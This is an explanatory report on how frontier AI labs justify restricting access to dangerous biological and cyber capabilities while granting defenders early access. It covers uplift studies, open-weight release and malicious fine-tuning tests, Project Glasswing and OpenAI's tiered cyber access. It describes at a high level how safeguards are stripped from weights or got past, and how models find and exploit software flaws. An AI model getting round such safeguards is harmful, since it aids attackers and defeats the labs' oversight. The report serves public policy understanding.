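# How frontier AI labs argue both for restricting access and for arming defenders

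## What did the labs argue in 2023?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are frontier labs, companies that train the most capable AI models. All three warn that powerful AI could help people carry out biological attacks and cyberattacks, and conclude that access to it needs limits. They also argue that the same AI is the best defence against such attacks, and that defenders (security teams, software maintainers, health agencies) should get it early. These arguments seem to conflict, because the labs want to keep the technology from some people and give it to others quickly, even where both groups would ask it to do nearly the same thing.

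Whether that can work depends on how people access a model. A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone with a copy can run and alter it. Some developers publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. The frontier labs keep their strongest models on their own servers and let customers send requests to them. This hosted access lets a company turn users away and apply safeguards: it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, filters inputs and outputs, monitors accounts and bans some of them. Someone with a private copy of the weights can avoid most of these controls.

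Safeguards are hard to design because harmful requests often look like useful ones. This is because much technical skill is dual-use, meaning that it serves both protection and harm. For example, a maintainer has to find a vulnerability (a software flaw that an attacker could use) before writing a patch, and an attacker has to find the same flaw to exploit it.

In the summer of 2023, the companies had not yet combined these arguments into one position. Anthropic mostly argued for restriction, with biology as its main example. OpenAI and Google wrote about defending software.

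### Amodei's forecast

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee on 25 July 2023. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) only briefly discussed present-day problems such as bias and the remote possibility of AI escaping human control. He asked the senators to focus on the next two to three years, when AI might become good enough at science and engineering for people to misuse it for large-scale destruction.

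Amodei's evidence was a six-month study that Anthropic had carried out with biosecurity experts. He said that some steps in using biology to cause harm require expertise that nobody can get from Google or a textbook. Anthropic and the experts tested whether current models could supply that expertise, and found that they could fill in some of the steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". From this, Amodei extrapolated that there was a substantial risk that models would fill in all the missing pieces in two to three years unless companies put guardrails in place.

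The extrapolation rested on a rough formula. Amodei measured the power of an AI system by multiplying the number of chips used in training, the speed of the chips and the efficiency of the algorithms. He estimated that the number of chips was growing two to five times a year, that their speed was doubling every one to two years, and that efficiency was doubling about every year. Together, these rates imply growth of six to twenty times a year. But the formula forecasts only inputs, not when a model will master a particular laboratory step, and for that link the senators had to rely on Anthropic's judgement. They had little to check that judgement against, because Amodei described the study only in broad terms and offered the details in private briefings.

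Anthropic had already trained its models to resist harmful biological requests and had built systems to catch users who made them. Amodei did not think this would be enough. Bad actors could build their own AI from scratch, steal a model from a company's servers, or repurpose an open-source model once a powerful enough one existed. (The last of these became the core of the labs' case against releasing weights.)

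He asked Congress for three things:

- **A secure supply chain**, from chip-making equipment and chips to the trained models themselves, with strict cybersecurity standards for the companies that store them.
- **Mandatory testing and auditing** of new models, both during training and before release, with national security risks at the top of the list. Amodei accepted that this might slow AI development substantially, and said that a slowdown "may be a necessary outcome".
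- **Funding for measurement**, because the science of testing AI was in its infancy. He suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement agency, oversee the work.

Amodei's three requests match his worries fairly closely. Control over chips makes it harder for an adversary to build a model, and security standards make it harder to steal one. But all three requests concern AI, and he did not ask for biological defences: early detection of outbreaks, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, or money for vaccines.

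That omission is a little surprising, because the testimony also contains an early version of the argument for defence. Amodei wrote that "the danger and the solution to the danger are often coupled" to explain why a company so worried about AI would build it at all. His examples were techniques for making AI models themselves safer, such as training a model to follow explicit principles, attacking it on purpose to expose bad behaviour, and studying its inner workings. He argued that Anthropic needed to be at the frontier to develop these techniques and to see risks coming. In 2023, Amodei used this coupling as a reason for Anthropic to have powerful AI, but not yet as a reason to give it to anyone else.

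### Grants for defenders

OpenAI had argued for arming defenders eight weeks earlier, on 1 June 2023, when it launched its Cybersecurity Grant Program, a $1 million fund intended to help advanced AI benefit defenders "first and most". The company cited an old complaint in computer security, that a defender has to be right every time and an attacker only once. It hoped that AI and better coordination among defenders could change that balance.

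The programme was small, with enough funding for at most a hundred units of $10,000. OpenAI awarded these as money, credits for using its models or an equivalent. It suggested projects such as finding security problems in source code, patching vulnerabilities automatically, sorting through incidents and moving old programs to safer programming languages. OpenAI would not consider offensive-security projects "at this time".

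That exclusion is hard to apply, because finding flaws in source code was on OpenAI's own list of defensive projects and is also how many attacks begin. OpenAI's *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2024) reported more than 600 applications and described some of the projects the company supported. A group at Boston University was making language models better at detecting and fixing vulnerabilities, and one at Santa Cruz was designing software agents that respond to network intruders without human direction. Researchers at MIT were automating parts of red-teaming, in which security staff test a system by attacking it with permission. Grantees could therefore study attack techniques, but OpenAI seems to have required a protective purpose, which is a judgement about people more than about the capability.

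Several of the other grants had little to do with using AI to defend ordinary software. David Wagner's laboratory at Berkeley worked on defenses against prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in text that a model will read. Adam Breuer's group at Dartmouth worked on stopping attackers from reconstructing a model's private training data. Both projects are useful for protecting AI systems, but they would not help a hospital keep intruders out of its network, except perhaps where the hospital itself runs AI. OpenAI also gave free ChatGPT subscriptions to many people in the security community.

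OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026) announced a further $10 million through the same grant programme, ten times the original fund, all in API credits, which pay for use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI wanted teams that had already found and fixed vulnerabilities in open-source software and critical infrastructure. The announcement also opened a vetted-access programme that gives approved users a stronger or less restricted model than the public gets. By then OpenAI was offering defenders early use of a capability that it restricted for others, which the 2023 grants had not done.

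### Google's framework

Google published its Secure AI Framework on 8 June 2023, a week after OpenAI launched its programme. Unlike that programme, the framework is mostly about protecting AI systems from attackers who steal a model, corrupt its training data, slip malicious instructions into its inputs or extract confidential information from it. SiliconANGLE's news report *Google releases Secure AI Framework to help companies protect AI models* (2023), published the same day, also described it as a set of practices against hacking.

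The framework has six elements. Google advised organisations to:

1. extend their existing security protections to AI systems;
2. monitor those systems and include them in plans for detecting and responding to threats;
3. automate defences, using AI, to keep pace with attackers;
4. apply consistent controls across all their platforms;
5. keep testing those controls and adjusting them;
6. assess AI risks in the setting of the business process that uses the AI.

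Only the third is about using AI for defence. Google reasoned that adversaries would probably use AI to increase the scale of their attacks, so defenders needed it to respond quickly and at reasonable cost. In the framework, Google did not discuss biological misuse, call for keeping powerful models from the public, or promise that defenders would get anything first.

Protection against theft matters to the argument for restriction because a company can enforce safeguards on its own servers only as long as the model's weights stay there. Amodei asked for binding security standards for this reason, while Google offered voluntary guidance for any organisation that uses AI. Google still presents its framework with the same six elements.

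### How the forecast fared

The period two to three years after Amodei's testimony ran from July 2025 to July 2026. Anthropic acted slightly earlier, in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than any earlier model. These included filters that block a narrow class of weapons-related information in real time and more than a hundred security controls against theft of the weights. Anthropic took this precaution because it could no longer confidently rule out the danger, though it had not determined that the model needed the protection.

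OpenAI took the same step two months later. In June it had written in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected coming models to reach "High" capability, the level at which a model could meaningfully help people with basic relevant training create known biological or chemical threats. In July it applied that rating to ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that carries out tasks on the web. Fortune (2025) reported that this was the first OpenAI product to receive it. Yet OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached that level. Seven outside experts who tested the model thought it could help graduate students with laboratory experience a good deal, but they also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

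Both decisions of 2025 were consistent with the forecast but did not confirm it. The companies had evidence about marginal risk, the harm that a model adds beyond what people could already do without it, and most of that evidence concerned planning. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had the internet, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans, and those written with Claude 4 models scored much higher and contained far fewer critical failures. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares such trials, lists the improvement as 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's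 one laboratory trial, in 2024, had eight participants and showed no benefit from AI.

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei looked back on these measurements and put the effect in mid-2025 at "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success". This claim is stronger than the published trials support, because a plan that earns a higher grade is still some distance from a working weapon. Anthropic itself had called such trials imperfect proxies.

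Two independent teams published larger studies in February 2026, with results that seem at first to conflict. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts working without AI on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not using the models to their full ability. Almost 90% reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the safeguards.

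The other study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in a real laboratory. It randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without their safety filters. Participants worked by themselves for eight weeks on tasks that together represented the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

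In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had surveyed 77 forecasters and specialists about the trial, and almost everyone had expected more. Hong and colleagues report that the forecasts were 12% without AI and 27% with it.

Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, and its result does not prove that AI gives no help. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a doubling but not a tripling, though this figure and Amodei's measure different things.

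The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests the simplest way to reconcile the two studies, which is that AI may help novices much more with digital analysis than with physical lab work. That counts against the strong form of Amodei's forecast, at least for the models of mid-2025. If a model could fill in *all* the missing pieces for a beginner, more than four people in 77 should have finished.

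On the labs' own ratings, Amodei's forecast came roughly true towards the end of his window. Anthropic stated in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model's successor, Mythos 5.1, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In 2025 the company had said only that it couldn't rule such help out. OpenAI was still treating its models as "High" in biology in August 2026. The absence of an AI-assisted biological attack would not refute the forecast, since Amodei was describing what would happen without guardrails.

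Independent evidence on the newer models is thin. A very small trial in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared two groups of novices, each planning with a different recent model, and found no material help from either model, but the result was not statistically significant. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) is more informative. It reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks from the laboratory trial and found that the models had often given wrong advice. In one task, many people counted as having prepared correctly had gone to the bench with an approach that could not work. Of the 29 who had a workable approach, 12 (41%) succeeded, compared with the roughly 21% implied by the original count. For that task, lack of hands-on skill was a smaller obstacle than it had seemed. The paper also reports that 2026 models no longer make several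 of the mistakes, so a repeat of the trial could find more help than the first one did.

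## Why do Anthropic and OpenAI withhold the weights of their strongest models?

In his written testimony, Amodei listed a powerful open-source model as one way around Anthropic's safeguards. He elaborated near the end of the hearing, when Senator Richard Blumenthal asked the witnesses about open release. According to Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, Amodei said that a company that controls a model can moderate its use, and can alter the model or revoke a person's access if that person misuses it. After an uncontrolled release, he said, the company can no longer alter the model or revoke access, and "it's entirely out of your hands".

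### The case against release

A company cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, which matters because safety tests are unreliable. Amodei told the senators that companies would probably test a model, think it safe and turn out to be wrong "at least once, and unfortunately, perhaps repeatedly", so he supported a mechanism for recalling models. OpenAI had reasoned the same way in 2020, when it put GPT-3 behind an API, which lets developers send requests to a model on the company's servers. It preferred this to an open release "where access cannot be adjusted" if the model turned out to have harmful uses.

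Release also weakens safeguards. During training, a model learns to refuse dangerous requests, and more training can undo that. Filters are usually separate programs that run alongside the model, so someone with a private copy can leave them out. OpenAI (2024) told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency collecting views on open weights, that a malicious user who has the weights can often remove the safeguards. Retraining is also cheap. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who testified beside Amodei, contrasted the roughly $100 million cost of training a large model with the very small cost of tuning an existing one for a new purpose. Amodei said there might be ways to release weights with guardrails that are harder to circumvent. He called this "a much harder problem" and wanted the senators to challenge advocates of open release to solve it.

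The third difficulty is that nobody can watch what people do with a private copy. OpenAI gave the NTIA a real example. Working with Microsoft, it had found state-backed hackers using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 to help with their operations, studied their activity and disrupted it. OpenAI argued that with the weights, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without ever contacting the company. The example is good evidence that hosted access lets a company detect misuse, but weaker evidence that the company prevents much harm, because hackers who lose an account can move to another model, and how much that hinders them depends on how good the other model is.

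Finally, a thief who copies the weights gets everything an open release would have provided. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) called for protection far beyond the normal standard for commercial technology. Its main proposal was two-party control, under which no employee has permanent access to critical systems and anyone who needs access must ask a colleague for it, giving a reason and a time limit. Anthropic was still putting this into practice at the time. It designed the security controls it added in 2025 mainly against sophisticated criminals and other non-state groups, so it is unclear how well they would hold up against a determined government. OpenAI's policy in October 2023, quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, was to share the weights of its unreleased models only with Microsoft.

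Neither company argues against all open models. Amodei said that open source is good for most sciences, that small and medium-sized models have a place, and that even the largest open models of 2023 carried fairly limited risks, but he objected to where the trend was going. OpenAI told the NTIA that developers should assess a model for catastrophic risk only if it costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more to create, because testing smaller models would burden their developers for little benefit. Both companies therefore need a way to decide when a model is too dangerous to release, and OpenAI has changed its method several times.

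### OpenAI's record from GPT-2 to gpt-oss

In 2019 OpenAI was unsure whether people would use GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, for things like phishing emails. It released a small version, then larger ones in stages, watching for misuse after each release. It saw no significant misuse and published the full weights.

OpenAI did not release the weights of GPT-3 and offered access through an API instead. It said the API would let it respond to misuse and bring in revenue to help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The commercial reason is relevant to the charge that the labs' safety arguments are self-serving, though OpenAI was open about it. With GPT-4, in March 2023, OpenAI also withheld the model's size, its training data, and the methods and hardware used to train it. The technical report cited both competition and safety as reasons.

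A year later, OpenAI told the NTIA that open releases and hosted products were both useful. It cited CLIP, which connects images with text, and Whisper, which transcribes speech, as models whose weights it had published. The choice between open and hosted release was supposed to depend on measured risk. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI would not deploy a model that it rated "High" risk unless safeguards brought the risk down to "Medium". That rule is much harder to satisfy for an open release, because some of the safeguards that make a hosted model acceptable no longer apply once people have the weights.

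In the same comment, OpenAI reported that its study of GPT-4 had found no significant marginal risk in biology, and that even its most capable models were not especially risky. On that evidence, biological danger can hardly explain why OpenAI was still withholding GPT-4's weights. Better explanations are concern about the state-backed hackers, caution about what the tests might have missed, and competition.

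In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. It had told the NTIA that a serious test before an open release should include the ways a malicious person might modify the model, and it ran such a test on gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, called malicious fine-tuning, in which the researchers retrained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at misuse. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and trained the model on them, with access to web browsing, by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in breaking into a deliberately flawed system.

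Wallace and colleagues then compared the retrained models with other companies' open models and with OpenAI's closed ones. The retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that was below the "High" level in both fields. They found that gpt-oss might add slightly to biological capability compared with other open models, but did not advance it substantially. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b on most of the biology tests. An internal safety group reviewed the work and agreed that gpt-oss-120b had not reached "High", even after OpenAI applied its best training methods.

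The test was demanding in that few attackers could retrain a model as well as OpenAI can. But it measured what was possible with the methods of mid-2025, and people can keep the weights indefinitely and may find better methods. The comparison with other open models can also mislead, because each release raises the baseline for the next. Each release in a series could look harmless even if together they add a lot of capability.

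In July 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent its "High" rating and kept the system on its own servers. By August, it was publishing the weights of models below that threshold while keeping its most capable systems hosted. Google similarly releases the weights of its Gemma models but withholds those of Gemini, its flagship.

### Does an open release add much risk?

Critics of the labs reply that a dangerous-sounding capability is not enough, and that someone who wants to restrict a model should show the marginal risk of releasing it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this idea into a procedure. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps:

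1. specify the threat;
2. work out how large the risk already is without open models;
3. work out which defences already exist;
4. produce evidence of the extra risk that comes from releasing weights;
5. ask how hard it would be to defend against that extra risk;
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

Phishing shows how the steps work. Criminals could write convincing emails long before they had language models, and an email provider can block a malicious link whoever wrote the message. An open model that writes good emails might therefore add little risk. It could add more if it let one criminal write personal messages to a million people, and under the procedure, anyone who claims this must provide evidence.

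Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons and found too little evidence to measure the marginal risk of open models. They concluded that researchers often disagreed because they had studied different steps of the risk analysis and made different assumptions. This was a fair criticism of the labs in early 2024, when OpenAI's own study of GPT-4 had found no significant effect, but it does not show that release is safe. If nobody can measure the risk or reverse a release, waiting is reasonable, at least for the strongest models. The labs' later evidence on biology is also more worrying than what they had in 2024.

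The result also depends on the comparison. A model's weights may add a lot to what people can do with a search engine but much less to what they can already do with a hosted model. Most of the novices Zhang and colleagues studied had little trouble with safeguards, and the weaker the safeguards on hosted models are, the less safety a company gains by withholding the weights.

Two members of the same group, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued more broadly in a 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, that whether an output is harmful usually depends on its context, which the model often lacks. A request for a persuasive email can come from a marketing department or a fraudster, and the text may be the same. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that society should put most of its defences against misuse outside the model, for example in email filters.

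This is a good argument against relying on trained refusals, but I'd-know-it-when-I-see-it judgements about users are easier for a company that hosts the model.

A company that hosts its own model can look at an account's history and at patterns across many requests, which someone who only publishes weights can't see. OpenAI caught the state-backed hackers this way. In its comment to the NTIA, though, OpenAI accepted a large part of the conclusion. It wrote that if a future model proved dangerous to release, reducing the risk might depend on making the outside world more resilient. For biology, it suggested better screening of DNA orders and better detection of outbreaks, neither of which needs AI.

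The remaining objection to withholding weights comes from the defenders the labs say they want to help. A bank or hospital may be unwilling, or legally unable, to send confidential code and network records to an outside company. With the weights, its security team can run a model on its own machines, adapt it to its own software and keep using it whatever the developer decides. OpenAI itself lists local use and modification among the benefits of open weights. Trivedi and Meysenburg (2024), in *Comments of New America's Open Technology Institute*, counted cybersecurity among both the benefits and the risks of open models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) argues more broadly for ownership, with examples such as a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market.

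Vetted access answers only part of this objection. It can give a security team a stronger model, but the team still has to send its data to the developer and can still lose access. But a company that publishes weights to help hospitals also gives them to attackers, who have used open models too. Whether defenders or attackers gain more probably depends on how quickly defenders can act on what they find.

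### How far behind are open models?

Withholding weights achieves less if someone else soon publishes an equally capable model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open models took to match closed ones, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. For each major open model, he counted back from the day its weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had reached its score.

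| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

On 3 December 2026 the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon Ergo, the leading American open model, was 177 days behind.

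Other measures give different gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the gap has averaged four months since January 2026. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) reported that the model ranked second only to Claude Opus 5.5 on another Artificial Analysis score. But open models tend to look better on public tests than on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten on the private ones. Raschka also notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

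General benchmark scores can also understate how far open models trail closed ones in the skills that worry the labs. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 came close to the leading closed models on popular benchmarks but was far behind them in an independent British test of cyber ability.

Withholding weights therefore delays the spread of these capabilities by months, and perhaps somewhat longer for hacking. In 2024, OpenAI told the NTIA that that year's frontier capabilities would "eventually proliferate widely". It suggested using the delay to give operators of critical infrastructure early access, much as security researchers keep a new vulnerability quiet until defenders have had time to patch it.

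Moonshot has tried to limit the danger differently, by publishing the weights of a model with reduced hacking ability. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related material from the training data and practice tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro, while keeping general coding skills. It did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot also argued that open models improve security by letting more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called Moonshot's account of the reduction frank and unusual for a product launch.

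Moonshot tested the result on its own benchmark, where a model must find and exploit software flaws in a controlled environment. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, while the release version solved 81%. The older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, so the cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement. That may be because finding and exploiting flaws draws heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

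Still, the cuts made a difference by the marginal-risk standard, because they kept Kimi K3.1 Pro below the 85.7% that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, scored on the same test. Moonshot published the weights in early November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that anyone could now run the model independently.

A gap in a model's training stays with the weights wherever they go, unlike a filter on a company's server. But people who have the weights can try to fill the gap by training the model on the missing material, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Moonshot's two scores compare the model with and without the cuts and do not measure how much of the lost skill this retraining would restore.

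## How do the labs restrict a capability and give it to defenders at once?

Anthropic and OpenAI accept that a lab cannot keep a capability from attackers for long by withholding it if open models and competitors catch up within months. They argue that restriction delays attackers, and that defenders need the capability during the delay to fix what attackers would otherwise exploit later. Without those fixes, restriction only postpones the attacks. Early access also does little for defenders if attackers get the same model on the same day.

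### Buying time

In June 2026, Anthropic estimated that the delay would last 6 to 12 months. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) forecast that by then many other companies would have models as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model at the time, and could release them without safeguards. OpenAI gave no date, but its *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) said such AI would almost certainly become available worldwide. OpenAI hoped that democracies could first turn their temporary lead into a lasting defensive advantage.

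People outside the labs had made similar arguments a year earlier, in 2025. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, wrote about "adaptation buffers", the periods between when a capability first appears and when it spreads widely, which society can use to prepare. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed "differential access", in which developers favour defenders when they share advanced cyber capabilities.

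Suppose, with invented dates, that a software vendor gets a restricted model and finds a serious flaw in its hospital records system four weeks later. The vendor takes four more weeks to confirm the flaw and two to write a patch, which it releases in week 10. One hospital installs the patch within a month. Another updates its systems only once a year and installs it in week 50. If rival models arrive after 12 months, both hospitals are safe from this flaw. If they arrive after six months, the second hospital is exposed for about 24 weeks. The patch may even increase its risk, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. The delay also doesn't fix flaws that nobody looked for.

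### Project Glasswing

Anthropic first gave its restricted model, Mythos Preview, to organisations it picked. On 7 April 2026, *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven launch partners: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google; the hardware makers Apple, NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco; the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay for the model, and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

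The case for choosing a few large organisations is that one fix in widely used software protects everyone who installs it. For example, Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it, and the maintainers could fix it once for all their users.

By late May, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic's May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), could not describe most of these without putting users at risk, so Anthropic's own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects gives a clearer picture of what happens after a model reports a flaw:

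| Stage | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people, mostly at outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real and that severe | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

(The last two rows include some flaws that Anthropic reported without a full check, at the maintainers' request.)

About 91% of the flaws that people checked were real, though only 62% were as severe as the model had estimated. But maintainers had patched only about one in seven of the serious flaws reported to them. Anthropic explained that many of the reports were recent, that it was probably missing some patches released quietly, and that the maintainers were overloaded. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic concluded that the bottleneck had moved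 from finding flaws to checking, disclosing and patching them.

Companies that owned their code moved faster. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, a scanning product, used the public model Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. This count is not directly comparable to the earlier one because it isn't limited to serious flaws. Still, the difference suggests that who is responsible for the code can matter as much as which model they have.

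In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including operators in power, water and healthcare. For most of its partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect over 100 million people. It also said it would shift its support towards fixing flaws, and in August *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. Roughly 200 organisations is still far fewer than the hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers that Anthropic estimated would probably need the most advanced tools.

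### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic also wanted to sell models this capable to the public. On 2 June it wrote that it and, as far as it knew, every other developer had "yet to develop" the necessary safeguards. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, which Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described as Anthropic's first general-use model of this class. Anthropic was presumably close to finishing the safeguards by 2 June, but the quick release shows how short a restriction can be.

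The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reported that Fable, the public version, and Mythos, the restricted one, share one base model. Fable has conservative safeguards, and Mythos drops some of them for selected partners in areas such as cybersecurity. A US export-control order interrupted access to both that June, but Anthropic has kept the split in later versions.

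Safeguards check each request to the current public version of Claude Fable. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, when the safeguards flag a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older and less capable model usually answers it instead. Safeguards also limit legitimate users. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that those on the company's public models block most cyber work, although customers can still use the models to review code and patch known problems.

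This arrangement depends heavily on the filters, because the public models have much of the restricted capability. On one cybersecurity test, Anthropic reports 76.3% for the restricted Mythos 5.2 and 67.6% for the public Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. An attacker who got past Opus's safeguards would have a model not very far behind Mythos.

### OpenAI's levels of access

In February 2026, OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, a vetted-access programme that checks who is asking, because defenders and attackers can word a request identically. OpenAI expected other companies' cyber-capable models, including open-weight ones, to be widely available soon, and wanted defenders to have its best models first.

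In its April plan, OpenAI called its approach "controlled acceleration". The company would give strong models to trusted defenders quickly, but ask for stricter vetting, security and monitoring as the models became more powerful or permissive. If the danger grew, it could block more requests, reduce how much an account could use, move users to a lower level of access or remove them.

In the plan, OpenAI also argued against limiting such models to "a very small number of approved partners". It named no company, but the description fits Project Glasswing, which Anthropic had announced that month. OpenAI argued that attackers would not wait, and that they could already do real harm with mid-tier models. Defence is spread across banks, local governments, hospitals and water utilities. Many of the smaller organisations cannot operate an advanced model themselves, so OpenAI planned to reach them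 through security companies and government programmes.

The better design depends on where the flaw is. A small programme works well for flaws in widely used software, because a few vendors can fix them for everyone. But only a water utility, or a company working for it, can repair that utility's badly configured network. The broader programme helps fix more of these problems, but it also creates more accounts that criminals could steal and more chances to approve the wrong person.

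OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the access levels with one example. A user asks the model for a working demonstration of a published flaw, which a defender might need to confirm that a patch works. The user then asks the model to try the demonstration on a live system.

| Access level | Response |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, standard | Declines to write the demonstration, and offers safer ways to check whether a system is affected |
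| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Writes the demonstration and a test server for it, but declines to try it on a live system |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Prepares the live test and runs it successfully on a test service |

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. A request does not show whether the user has permission to test the target system, so OpenAI relies on vetting users beforehand and monitoring their accounts afterwards.

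In August, OpenAI reorganised the programme, now called Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for most defensive work, and Daybreak Red is for people who test security by attacking systems with permission. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had been getting refusals from all the leading models. It also said that OpenAI had days earlier delayed its next model, Astra, because of its hacking ability.

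Blue made little difference to the riskiest work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models carried out advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them with standard access and 2.0% with Blue, while the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%. Blue removes the filters around the model but not the refusals trained into it, so OpenAI had to train a different model to remove those. The test measured how often a model would respond, not how useful the response was.

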